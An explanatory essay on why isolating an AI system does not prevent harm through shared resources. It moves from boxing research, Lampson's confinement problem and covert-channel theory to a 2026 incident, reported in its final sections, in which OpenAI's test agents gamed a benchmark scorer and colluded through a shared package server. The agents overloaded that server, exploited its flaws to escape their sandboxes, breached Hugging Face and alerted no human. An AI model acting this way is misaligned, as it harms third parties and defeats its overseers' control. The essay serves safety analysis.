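# Why isolating an AI system does not stop harm through shared resources

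## What the argument from isolation claims, and which step fails

AI containment, which researchers also call boxing or confinement, limits what an AI system can affect by restricting its connections. A developer may unplug the network cable or give the system access to only a few files. The developer expects that a system with no way to reach the outside can do no damage there, whatever its aims, and so does not have to trust it.

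The expectation is often correct. It fails when the contained system and the people outside depend on the same computers, the same chip market or the time of the same few specialists, because one side can then harm the other without any connection between them. Butler Lampson described a version of this problem for ordinary computer programs in 1973, and it recurred in 2026 in incidents involving AI systems.

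### How developers isolate a system, and why

An AI model by itself takes in text or images and produces an output, usually more text. Many developers now run models as agents, which work on a task over many steps by using tools, running commands, reading the results and choosing what to run next. An agent that can run commands can also delete the wrong files or break into another machine, so developers usually put it in a sandbox, a computing environment that restricts its interfaces. An interface is a connection meant to carry data or commands between a system and something else, such as a network port, a shared folder, a screen and keyboard, or the control line of a robot arm.

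Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, reviewed the usual tools for isolating an AI system. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine about as capable as a person across most kinds of task.) Some sandboxes use the operating system to list the files and other resources a program should use and block the rest. Virtual machine software runs a second operating system inside the first and limits the inner one's control of the hardware. An air gap physically separates a computer from any outside network. Security researchers keep finding bugs in sandboxes and virtual machines, and staff may break an air gap by adding a connection to get round a technical problem.

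The main reason to isolate an AI system is to test it. Babcock and colleagues imagined a capable system trained to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in a Mario game that let them run their own code, which a player can use to set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number that fits in its four-byte field. A capable system could find the same bugs. If it could get a still higher score by acting outside the game, it could go on to look for flaws in the software that runs the game, and then in the server underneath. It could do all this without malice. The developers would want to know in advance whether their system behaves like this, but they have to run it to find out, so they need a safe place to run it.

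Rules and safety tests can also assume that isolation prevents harm. A deployment boundary is the point, set by law or a developer's policy, at which a model counts as in use and stricter duties apply. A model that runs only in its developer's sandbox may not count as in use, and so may avoid those duties. A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would keep harm within a limit even if the model were trying to cause it. Its result depends on which routes for harm the testers considered.

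### The argument in steps

Let X be anything outside the sandbox that somebody cares about, and let harm to X mean leaving X worse off than it would otherwise have been. The argument from isolation then has the following steps.

1. The system has no working interface with X.
2. A system can harm X only through an interface with X.
3. So the system cannot harm X.

The argument from isolation holds that an AI system can cause harm only through an interface, so a developer who closes every interface prevents harm. It could be called the "incompatibility argument" (a descriptive label, not an established term), since the system and the outside world would have no way to connect. The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. Most of the debate on containment has concerned whether a developer can close every interface. The more basic problem is the premise that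 harm requires an interface.

Suppose a hospital runs its appointment software in a data centre, on the same machines as an AI developer's contained model. The two have no network path between them and no common account. The model's task grows until it takes the last free memory, and the appointment software stops. The model disrupted the hospital without sending it anything, because both depended on the same memory. Memory is here a shared resource, meaning anything that both the contained system and outsiders depend on, and whose state, supply or price the system can change. The claim that harm needs an interface is false for any outsider who depends on such a resource.

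A defender of the argument might answer that the memory was an interface after all. That makes the second premise true, but only by widening "interface" to mean any path from cause to effect, and nobody has verified the first premise in that sense. A developer can check that a machine has no network connection and that its list of permitted files is short, but no inspection of that kind can establish that the machine has no causal path of any sort to a hospital. With the narrow meaning, the developer can verify the first premise, but the second is false. Readers find the argument persuasive because they shift from one meaning to the other.

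### Four ways a shared resource carries harm

The crash in the data centre is an example of a system using up a resource. Memory, disk space and an online service's request quota can all run out, leaving none for the next user.

A system can also push up a resource's price. If the developer rents many more machines for the model, the hospital may pay more when it renews its contract. The developer signs the contracts, but the demand comes from running the model, and a stronger sandbox would not reduce it. Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside the activity an externality. Many of them treat price effects separately because the seller gains what the buyer loses, which matters for judging whether society as a whole is worse off. But the incompatibility argument is about harm to X, and the hospital is worse off either way.

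Another danger is that the model alters the contents of a shared resource. The appointment software and the model might load the same program library from a common disk, and the model might overwrite the library with a faulty version while doing its work. This could harm the hospital even though the model has an interface only with the disk. Sometimes a system can corrupt data without permission to write to it. Babcock and colleagues cite RowHammer, a pattern of computation that corrupts data by causing a fault in the memory hardware. Researchers have triggered it from inside a JavaScript interpreter, the part of a web browser that is supposed to keep a page's code under control.

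Finally, a shared resource can carry signals. The model might alternate between heavy and light use of the processor, while a program elsewhere on the machine decodes a message by timing its own slowdowns. A path that carries information but wasn't designed to is called a covert channel. A password that the model came across in its work could leave the sandbox this way.

These routes have different requirements. A signal does harm only if something receives it and acts on it. Altering a resource's contents requires write access or a hardware flaw. Using up a resource or raising its price requires only ordinary consumption, so a system can do either from inside a sandbox with no leaks or bugs, even if it has no goals involving the outside world.

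### Competition without contact

Ecology has an exact model of this. The R* rule ("R star"), which the American ecologist David Tilman formulated, predicts which of several species will survive when all of them live on one scarce resource. Picture two kinds of algae in a tank, both limited by the same dissolved phosphorus. Let R be the amount of phosphorus in the water. Each species grows at the rate rR/(K + R), where r is its fastest possible growth and K is the amount of resource at which it grows half that fast. Each dies at the rate m. If N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, they change over time like this:

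dN₁/dt = N₁ × [ rR/(K₁ + R) − m ]

dN₂/dt = N₂ × [ rR/(K₂ + R) − m ]

The first equation does not contain N₂, and the second does not contain N₁. The species do not eat, poison or touch each other. They affect each other only through R, which falls when either one feeds.

A population holds steady when growth equals death. Setting rR/(K + R) = m and solving for R gives the level at which this happens:

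R* = mK/(r − m)

If r = 1 and m = 0.5 for both species, R* equals K. Suppose the first species has K = 4 and the second has K = 1. Alone in the tank, the first species draws the phosphorus down to 4 and keeps it there. If a few cells of the second species are then added, they grow at 4/5 = 0.8 and die at 0.5, so they multiply until they have brought the phosphorus down to 1, where their growth rate has fallen to 0.5 and matches their death rate. At that level the first species grows at only 1/5 = 0.2 while still dying at 0.5. It therefore declines at a continuous rate of 0.3 per unit of time, which leaves about 5 per cent of it after ten units, and it eventually dies out. In many experiments with plankton grown together, the species with the lowest R* came to dominate.

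The model refutes the claim that harm always needs an interface by giving a counterexample, since its equations have no term for contact and one species still dies out. It is a poor guide to what AI systems will do, however, chiefly because of how it treats supply. Adding phosphorus to the tank does not save the first species, because the second multiplies until the level is back at 1. In a market, a shortage raises the price, which gives producers a reason to make more, and buyers can switch to something else in the meantime, so the shortage may pass. Markets also have different winners. Goods go to whoever will pay most, rather than to whoever can live on least as in the tank, and the losers usually pay more or get less but do not vanish.

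This is more reassuring over long periods than short ones, because capacity takes time to add. A factory can expand over some years, but nobody can add memory to a machine in the second before a program crashes, or train another specialist in a few days. Over such short periods, the tank is the better comparison.

### Who held the strong form

The strong form of the argument is that an isolated AI is harmless whatever it is like. It has circulated more as a common idea than as anyone's considered position. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, Bloom and Multicore report that people often propose it. They then ask whether anyone can keep the AI from interacting with the world, and whether it could talk its keepers into letting it out. Both doubts are about closing the interfaces, and if both had good answers, the entry would give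 no reason to reject the strong form.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) states the argument from isolation explicitly, although the paper presents a proof that containment is impossible. It argues that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether running it would harm humans. If such a procedure existed, it could be applied to a program that first runs any given Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) on some input and then harms people. This program does harm exactly when the machine finishes its run, so the procedure could be used to determine whether any Turing machine will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can do that.

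The proof works only if running the machine is harmless in itself, and Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by saying that a Turing machine "is isolated from the external world". That is true by definition for a mathematical object, so the theorem still holds. But a physical computer running the same program draws power and occupies hardware, forever if the program never finishes, so the premise does not carry over to a data centre. Alfonseca and colleagues also held that total containment is impossible in principle, and that complete isolation would forfeit the machine's benefits. The Max Planck Society's press release on their work, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, repeated the second point. It describes an AI cut off from the internet and all other devices, and the drawback it mentions is lost usefulness, which leaves unexamined the assumption that an AI with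 no contact has no effect.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, base a design on a similar premise. Their theoretical agent earns rewards in separate episodes and tries to maximize only the current episode's reward. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen and enters the rewards. Opening the door ends the episode. Until then, they write, the agent "cannot affect the outside world". In their sketch of the room, the operator is in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete shell, a second vacuum and another concrete shell inside a metal cage that blocks radio waves, with explosives to destroy everything if the pressure rises. They list four ways information can cross space: matter waves such as sound, packets of matter, light and gravitational waves. They dismiss neutrinos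 because a human body stops about one every few years.

The list leaves out the computer's electricity supply and the money and materials for a building that the paper describes as "within the budget of a nation or a large company". The omission hardly affects the paper's result, which concerns the agent's motive. Given an assumption about how much memory it takes to model the outside world, the paper proves that the agent will probably, in the long run, see nothing to gain by changing that world, because its rewards are final before the door opens. An agent that is unambitious in this sense can still use up resources that other people need.

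Other writers on boxing never held the strong form of the argument. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines the "oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. Its abstract concludes that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats boxing as physical or informational containment and allows for leaks through channels that nobody designed. A summary of the book from the IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, gives the example of an AI that operates devices in the room with radio waves, which it makes by moving electrons around inside its own processor.

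Babcock and colleagues judged that air-gapping a computer was not enough. They asked that a container also stop a system from communicating through radio interference, reading deleted files in a disk's free space, and storing anything that lasts from one test to the next. They wanted no side channel between experiments on the same hardware. They also considered persuasion a risk, and cited a role-play in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing the AI, talked people into releasing him even though they stood to lose money by it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey by Roman Yampolskiy, reports a general consensus among researchers that nobody can maintain confinement successfully. It quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who calls a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless".

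Containment researchers identified two of the four routes early on, signals and altered contents. They had much less to say about using a resource up or raising its price. Their definition of containment may be part of the reason. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a review of the field, describes containment as controlling what passes in and out between an AI and humans, which leaves out a rise in the price of electricity. Researchers were also mostly worried about escape, and a covert signal or a corrupted block of memory could help a system get out, while a large power bill could not. That priority was sensible when the dangerous system was hypothetical and the real ones were too small to affect market prices.

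### The repaired argument

The incompatibility argument needs one more condition before its conclusion follows.

1. The system has no working interface with X.
2. X depends on no resource whose state, supply or price the system can change.
3. A system can harm X only through an interface with X or through a resource on which X depends.
4. So the system cannot harm X.

"Depends" has to cover indirect dependence. A hospital that owns all its computers may buy drugs from a supplier that uses rented ones, so a shortage of machines can still affect the hospital's patients. The condition on resources also covers the operator who reads an oracle's answers. If people outside rely on what the operator does next, and the system can change that through what it writes, then the operator is a shared resource. The old worry about persuasion would then be one instance of the general problem.

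The added condition is much harder to check than the one about interfaces. A developer can list its own system's connections, but to list the shared resources it must also know what X depends on, and X may be someone the developer doesn't know. Read strictly, the condition is also almost never true, because every running computer draws on a power supply that others use. The developer can instead hope to show that the harm reaching X through a resource is at most the largest change the system can make to that resource, multiplied by the most X can lose per unit of change.

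If a quota limits the model to 10 per cent of the memory on a data-centre machine, and the hospital's appointment software and everything else on the machine never need more than the other 90 per cent, the hospital loses nothing through the model's use of memory. The quota does not affect the library that both programs load, messages encoded in the processor's load, or the price of the hospital's next contract, so each of those needs its own limit.

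## Lampson's confined program, 1973: leaks through the bill and the machine's load

Limiting the routes by which a program affects outsiders requires finding them first. Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, tried to find them in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), a paper about keeping secrets. His list includes the money a program costs and the machine time it uses.

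In 1973 many people shared one large computer, and a user could run a program that somebody else had written. Lampson calls the user the customer and the program the service. For example, a customer might give details of their income to a tax program. If the program calculates the tax wrongly, the customer has the wrong answer as evidence and can ask for compensation, but if it passes the income details to its owner, the customer will probably never find out. Lampson wanted a way to run any program, however hostile, without letting it pass the customer's information to anyone else. He called this the confinement problem. It was acceptable for a confined program to stop working, as long as it could not leak.

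### The leaks, from files to machine load

In the simplest leak, a service keeps data between runs and hands it over when its owner next calls it. The service can also write the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory, create a temporary file that the owner reads before the run ends, or send a message through the system's normal way for programs to communicate. These leaks all use storage and interfaces in ordinary ways, and an operating system can refuse permission for them.

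Refusing permission does not work for the bill, because the owner charges for the service and has to see what the customer owes. The service can choose an amount that encodes what it has learned. If the bill can be any amount from $10.00 to $20.23, the service has 1,024 amounts to choose from, enough to tell the owner which of 1,024 income bands the customer is in. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take stronger measures. If the owner pays for the computer time, the service can also encode data in the amount it uses. Lampson proposed making the customer pay for that time instead.

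File locks are a less obvious way to leak information. Many systems stop one user from writing to a file while another is reading it. A service with permission only to read the file can therefore signal to the owner by either opening it or leaving it closed, and the owner can find out which by trying to write to it.

The last channel on Lampson's list is the load on the machine, which the service can vary by changing how much it computes or how often it reads from the disk. Other people's work adds noise to the signal, but information theory provides codes that get a message through noise reliably. Lampson therefore concluded that the channel works as long as the service has any effect on performance, though it may be very slow. He credited this example and the one about file locks to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

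In about 1976, Bob Mullen of Honeywell showed that such a channel could carry typed text. A few days earlier, his colleague T. H. Van Vleck had dismissed these channels as too slow to matter while explaining the security of the Multics operating system to him. As Van Vleck recalls on the website Multicians, Mullen showed him two programs on a busy machine at MIT. Van Vleck typed into one, and the other typed out the same text a few seconds later, with an occasional X where it had lost a letter. The receiving program timed how long the machine took to fetch pages of a public file. Neither program broke a rule, since both had permission to read the file and the clock. Van Vleck concluded that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel".

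### Lampson's remedies and Lipner's reply

Lampson began with a rule strict enough to guarantee confinement. The program must keep no memory between runs and must not call any other program. He called this total isolation and immediately rejected it as impractical. A program needs the supervisor, the core of the operating system, to read a file or get a turn on the processor. Even these harmless-looking requests can leak information through file locks and the machine's load.

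He therefore allowed calls under a rule of transitivity: if a confined program calls a program that the customer does not trust, the called program must be confined too. The supervisor can't be confined, because it runs everything else, so the customer has to trust it. For the supervisor to deserve that trust, its designers must list every channel through it and block each one. Lampson admitted that probably no rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. For the sake of argument, he treated his own examples as a complete list.

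Some leaks are easy to block. If somebody wants to write to a file that the service is reading, the supervisor can give the service a private copy, so the writer learns nothing. For the bill and the load, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer decides what goes into the channel. The customer works out the bill in advance from a published price list, and the service can only accept or refuse the job. The customer also specifies a pattern of machine use, and the supervisor makes the program fit it by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. If that is too inefficient, the customer can accept a small leak and have the supervisor limit its rate.

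Steven Lipner replied in 1975 with *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*. Purdue University's lecture notes *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels* summarise his view. He thought a system could close the storage channels and the billing channel with little effect on performance, but closing the load channel seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". He considered giving each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity. A program that computes for one second would then see one second pass, even if other users' work made it take five. But the person at the terminal also has a sense of time, which no operating system controls. Lipner thought closing the channel might be impossible wherever programs share physical resources.

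Van Vleck later explained the penalty. To stop a program from signalling through its demand for the processor, the scheduler would have to reserve time slots for it in advance. The processor would have to sit idle during any slot the program did not need, because giving that slot to another program would reveal that it was free.

### Kemmerer's matrix

Lampson had told designers to enumerate the channels but had not said how. In 1982 Richard Kemmerer supplied a procedure, the shared resource matrix. An analyst lists the resources that several users share and splits each into attributes, since a file's contents may be private while its size is public. The matrix has a row for each attribute and a column for each basic operation. The analyst writes R in a cell if the operation reads the attribute and M if the operation modifies it. An operation counts as reading an attribute if its result,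 or the time it takes, depends on that attribute.

Here is a matrix for a small system in which users have private files and share one disk, one processor, some memory and a public file that only one user can open at a time.

| Attribute | Write to own file | Read own file | Open public file | Request memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of own file | M | R | – | – |
| Free disk space | R, M | – | – | – |
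| Whether the public file is in use | – | – | R, M | – |
| Free memory | – | – | – | R, M |
| Load on the processor | R, M | R, M | R, M | R, M |

The analyst looks for rows in which the contained program can perform an operation marked M and an outsider can perform one marked R. The contents of a private file are safe because only its owner can perform either operation on it. Free disk space is not safe, because writing a file uses up space and fails if the disk is full, so two users who cannot open each other's files can still affect each other. The processor's row is full because every operation takes processor time and takes longer when the processor is busy. To receive a message through the processor, the outsider also needs a clock, so Kemmerer's method treats this as a timing channel, with its own criteria.

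Engineers knew about the disk problem before there was a matrix to find it. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Jonathan Millen recalls a meeting about a secure operating system kernel at MITRE, an American research organisation. The kernel's designer explained that a program handling secret data could signal to one without clearance by using up the disk quota. Millen had just proved mathematically that the kernel obeyed the standard rules for classified data, which stop programs from reading files above their clearance or writing to files below it. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696* describes the same kind of signalling with a full disk.

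Kemmerer's method also covers indirect reads. Suppose one operation reads the amount of free memory and changes the length of a public queue. Anyone who can see the queue can then learn something about free memory, so the analyst adds an R to the memory row of the matrix. A hospital whose drug supplier rents computers depends on those computers in a similarly indirect way.

The procedure is only as complete as its list of attributes. An analyst studying an operating system has no reason to include a row for next year's price of computers, though it would have an M under every operation that adds to demand and an R for anyone who has to renew a contract. An analyst studying AI agents would also need a row for the contents of any package server the agents share with others, a resource that mattered in a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's test agents.

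### Noninterference, and why a fixed capacity breaks it

In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined what a secure system should achieve without listing any channels. Under their definition, one group of users does not interfere with the others if, for every history of commands, deleting the group's commands would leave the results the others see unchanged.

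Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a precise version, which is simple when there are only two parties. Call the contained program P and the outsider X. The system starts in state s₀, and every action belongs to either P or X. Let run(s, α) be the state that the system reaches from state s after a sequence of actions α, and let output(s, a) be the result of performing action a in state s. Let purge(α) be the same sequence with all of P's actions deleted. P does not interfere with X if, for every sequence α and every action a that X can perform,

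output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α)), a)

Nobody can check every possible sequence one by one. Goguen and Meseguer's unwinding theorem replaces that task with checking three conditions on single steps. It starts by grouping the states that look alike to X.

- If two states look alike to X, any action by X has the same output in both.
- If two states look alike to X, they still look alike after the same action.
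- No action by P takes the system to a state that looks different to X.

These are enough because the states reached by the full history and the purged one always look alike to X. Both histories start in the same state. An action that occurs in both keeps the two states alike for X, and P's deleted actions do not change X's view. X therefore gets the same output from both.

A shared resource of fixed capacity violates the condition on P's actions. Suppose a machine has 100 units of memory and X wants 60. If P has already taken x units, X gets

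min(60, 100 − x)

If P uses 30 units, 70 remain and X gets its full 60. If P uses 70, X gets only 30. Deleting P's action from the history would give X 60 in the second case, so the outputs differ. Noninterference requires them to match for every sequence of actions, so it fails even though they match when P uses 30. P therefore interferes with X if it can take more than 40 units, even if the two share no file, account or network connection.

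A fixed partition restores the property. If the operator reserves 60 units for X and 40 for P, X gets 60 whatever P does. But a fixed partition can waste capacity when demand changes. If X needs only 10 units one night, 50 sit idle even though P could use 70 and is limited to 40.

The operator could avoid the waste by lending X's idle units to P and taking them back the moment X needs them. If the operator can take them back instantly, X still gets 60 in every history. P can now learn something about X's demand, but that harms X only if the demand is secret. Lending works fairly well for processor time, which a scheduler can reassign in a fraction of a second. Memory is harder, because X must wait while the operator moves or discards P's data.

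Noninterference also does not require a partition to be fair. If the operator reserved 90 units for P and 10 for X, X would get 10 whether or not P acted, so the equation would hold even though X would be 50 units short. The definition compares a history in which P acts with one in which P does nothing, both on a machine the operator has already divided. It does not consider a history in which the operator never installed P. A proof of noninterference therefore covers what an AI system does inside its partition, but not what its developer took from others to create that partition.

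### Secrets and shortages

Lampson's successors knew that programs could exhaust resources, but they mostly treated exhaustion as a way to send messages. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, summarises an analysis of Secure Xenix, a hardened relative of Unix, that found 25 variables usable as covert channels. Using up the system's file records counted as a channel because another program could notice it. A system crash was listed among the "unexploitable channels", presumably because it also stops the receiver, though it would have been the most serious problem for anyone who depended on the machine.

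The usual measure of a covert channel, its capacity in bits per second, also misses the shortage. If P always holds 70 units, its usage doesn't vary, so it transmits nothing, but X is still 30 units short for as long as P runs. Conversely, P could leak a password through tiny changes in speed that barely affect X. Lampson's less demanding remedy, limiting the channel's capacity, would address the password leak but not the shortage. Goguen and Meseguer's definition does cover the shortage, because it compares P's behaviour with doing nothing.

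Other computer scientists have worked on shortages directly, especially for real-time systems, where programs must respond by a deadline. *Time Protection*, a project page from the Trustworthy Systems research group at UNSW Sydney, distinguishes temporal integrity, which real-time programs need, from temporal confidentiality, which keeps secrets. The group wants one model to provide both.

### How far partitioning has come

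The same group works on seL4, a small operating system kernel with mathematical proofs of its security. Researchers proved more than a decade ago that it has no storage channels, but that proof did not cover timing. Much of the timing problem comes from caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. When one program's data pushes out another's, the second program slows down and can measure the delay. *Time Protection* (2018), by Qian Ge and colleagues, proposes a remedy.

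Under time protection, the operating system gives each program its own part of the larger caches outside the processor core. It cannot split the caches and other records inside the core, so it clears them whenever it switches programs. It then waits until a fixed time has passed, because the time taken to clear them could reveal what the last program did.

Ordinary x86 and Arm processors held some state that no operating system could clear. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) reports that hardware researchers fixed this on an open-source processor with a new instruction. The instruction needed 0.4 per cent more silicon and took no longer than clearing the innermost data cache, which the system had to do anyway. *fence.t.s* (2024), by Nils Wistoff, Gernot Heiser and Luca Benini, extended the idea to a faster type of processor and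 closed every timing channel they tested inside the core.

A proof is harder than a test because manufacturers do not publish exactly how their processors behave. Buckley and colleagues set out to show that each program's activity touches only memory addresses in its own partition, which avoids the need to predict timing. If that holds and the hardware keeps to a stated contract, one program's activity cannot affect another's timing. Their model assumes a single core and programs that do not communicate with each other, and it leaves out the memory controller and the shared connections between cores.

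That proof is still unfinished. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, a conference talk given in September, Sison (2026) said that the original plan would have broken seL4's existing proofs in more than 685 places, and that a new approach avoids most of the damage. His group is also trying to let programs send data one way without opening a timing channel in the other direction. Copying the data between separate areas of memory closes the channel, but adds about 19 to 34 per cent to the work of handling each page. Reserving part of the cache for shared data wastes space, because a typical Arm board can divide its cache into only 16 parts.

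Commercial machines are further behind. An operator can give each virtual machine its own processors so they never compete for a turn, but the virtual machines still share caches and memory connections, as *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (2026) points out. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) tested five common kinds of container and virtual machine. All five leaked timing information through the memory that holds recently read files, and in a case study the researchers could identify, from across the boundary, some of what users and administrators were doing on a website. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports a channel between two graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, that had no direct link and shared only the host computer's memory.

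Cloud companies could partition their hardware more, but idle hardware is expensive. They already avoid placing different customers' programs on closely linked processor cores, according to *Nanvix* (2026), which also notes that a fixed allocation can leave resources unused. Companies that serve AI models gain a lot by packing several customers onto one chip, but *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes how those customers slow each other down through shared caches, memory connections and power supplies. Researchers have measured similar contention between the sandboxes of AI agents.

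## OpenAI's test agents and the shared package server, 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing in separate sandboxes affected one another, and then an outside company, through a server they all used. The server was a package registry, from which programmers and their tools download ready-made software. The agents left notes for one another on it and overloaded it until it stopped working. Some also used flaws in it to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in got most of the attention, but the notes and the overload are better evidence against the argument that isolation prevents harm, because neither required the agents to get past a barrier.

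### One server behind the sandboxes

OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, a virtual computer in the cloud. It wanted most of the agents to work alone, and for many tasks it cut off the internet. But agents often need software that isn't already on their machines, and letting every sandbox download from public package registries would have given each one a route to the internet. OpenAI therefore ran its own registry, using JFrog's Artifactory software. Its technical report on the incident says the aim was to let agents install packages with less direct contact with the outside.

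The registry was part of the isolation, but it also connected the sandboxes. Many sandboxes logged in to it with the same credential, and agents found that they could leave files there as well as download them. The registry could also reach the internet, because it had to fetch the packages that agents asked for. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) add in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the registry product does not separate its users' activity, so agents could see what others were installing before anyone left a message.

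### Leaving notes with ordinary access

On May 8, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible, though OpenAI had not meant it to be. The agent tried to break out through the package server and failed, but the attempt left a file there. Four days later, in another run, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note on the server asking for it. From May 13, other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board.

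Although the agent on May 8 attempted an attack, OpenAI states that the agents built the board with credentials the company had given them, "without exploiting a vulnerability". The notes would have passed between the sandboxes even if every sandbox had worked as designed, much as a confined program in Lampson's paper could leak data by writing a file that the program's owner later read.

OpenAI had connected each agent to the server only for installing software, so the server was not an interface between the agents in the narrow sense, even though it carried their messages. An inspector who checked the sandboxes one at a time would have found nothing wrong with any of them.

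A request for a missing file does little harm in itself, but the board became harmful as agents used it to share ways around OpenAI's restrictions and as new models trained while it existed. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model on June 11, with access to the server and to messages left by earlier models. This model later led the attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. OpenAI believes that training reinforced the habit and probably made agents more likely to turn the server into a message board again during tests.

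### Overloading the server

On May 26, agents first used a flaw in the package server to make it fetch material from the internet for them, relying partly on information from the board. In a test called ExploitGym, an agent must attack a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, known as the flag, as proof. On June 26, some agents taking this test found a flaw in the package server that gave them administrator powers over it, and they soon ran their own commands there.

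Late on July 4, the server stopped working. OpenAI attributes the outage to a sustained high volume of agent activity and does not describe it as sabotage. Any sandbox that needed a package from the server could not get it, regardless of what its own agent had done. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI paused some evaluations while it investigated, and it did not restart its cybersecurity tests until July 7.

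The outage is an example of harm by using up a shared resource, though not a pure one. Some agents had held administrator powers for eight days by then, and OpenAI has not published how much of the load came from those agents. But ordinary requests also take up capacity, so a limit on each agent's requests might have prevented the outage if it had accounted for the number of agents running at once.

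### Breaking through to Hugging Face

OpenAI took the server offline on July 5. That day and the next, it withdrew the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator powers, restricted the requests they could make and built a fresh copy of the server. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board. The managers running the response did not know how significant the board was.

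Agents began exchanging messages through the server again on July 8, the day after the tests resumed. Wijk and colleagues found that agents could post to the new board with only the permissions they needed to install packages, and that agents had invented this way of communicating more than once. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it did not know that others had begun exchanging messages elsewhere on the server some five hours earlier. Within three hours of the main board's first message, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

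The agents also got back onto the internet through previously unknown flaws in the package server. One agent first took control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. OpenAI's network controls still blocked the agent from the internet, so it went through the package server. Agents then broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and used it as a base for further attacks.

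On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, agents uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to disclose secrets, and they later ran their own commands on those servers. Within 13 hours of compromising one process, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. Activity fell on July 12 after a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why they stopped. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

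On July 19, agents based on a different unreleased model found material for a signing key that the attackers had left on the package server during earlier runs, and used it to make themselves administrators again. Babcock and colleagues had warned against this kind of storage that persists between tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also got into OpenAI's own cloud systems that day and read 956 stored secrets.

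The attack on Hugging Face fits the older debate about containment. OpenAI had tried to block access to the internet, but agents got through by exploiting software flaws, and software without those flaws would have stopped them. Fixing those flaws would not have stopped the notes or the overload. The fixes of early July partly tested this. OpenAI withdrew the credential and blocked the flaws it knew of, but the agents had a new board within two days because they could still write to a server that other agents could read.

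The notes also made the break-in easier because each agent could build on what the others had posted. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials, and a different one was the first to run commands on the company's servers. Testing one agent at a time would not have shown what they could do as a group.

### Impossible tasks and the agents' motive

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent). Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Some of the unsolved tasks may be impossible, because the specified weakness does not always allow an attack. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators think it does not allow one in roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs.

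Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Within hours of finding one another, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI gives a different motive in its technical report, where it writes that agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online".

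The evidence comes from the reasoning that agents wrote down as they worked. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The AI judged that 97 were interested in the scorer, that this was the main motive for about 60, and that about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These categories overlap because such records could also contain clues about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

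The agents were also wrong about the scorer, which in OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that most of the agents already had the correct flag and that the attack did not raise their scores.

The agents did not have to be hostile to Hugging Face to do this. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. Others went along because they hoped to find something useful or wanted to help the group. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

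### What the outside investigators could see

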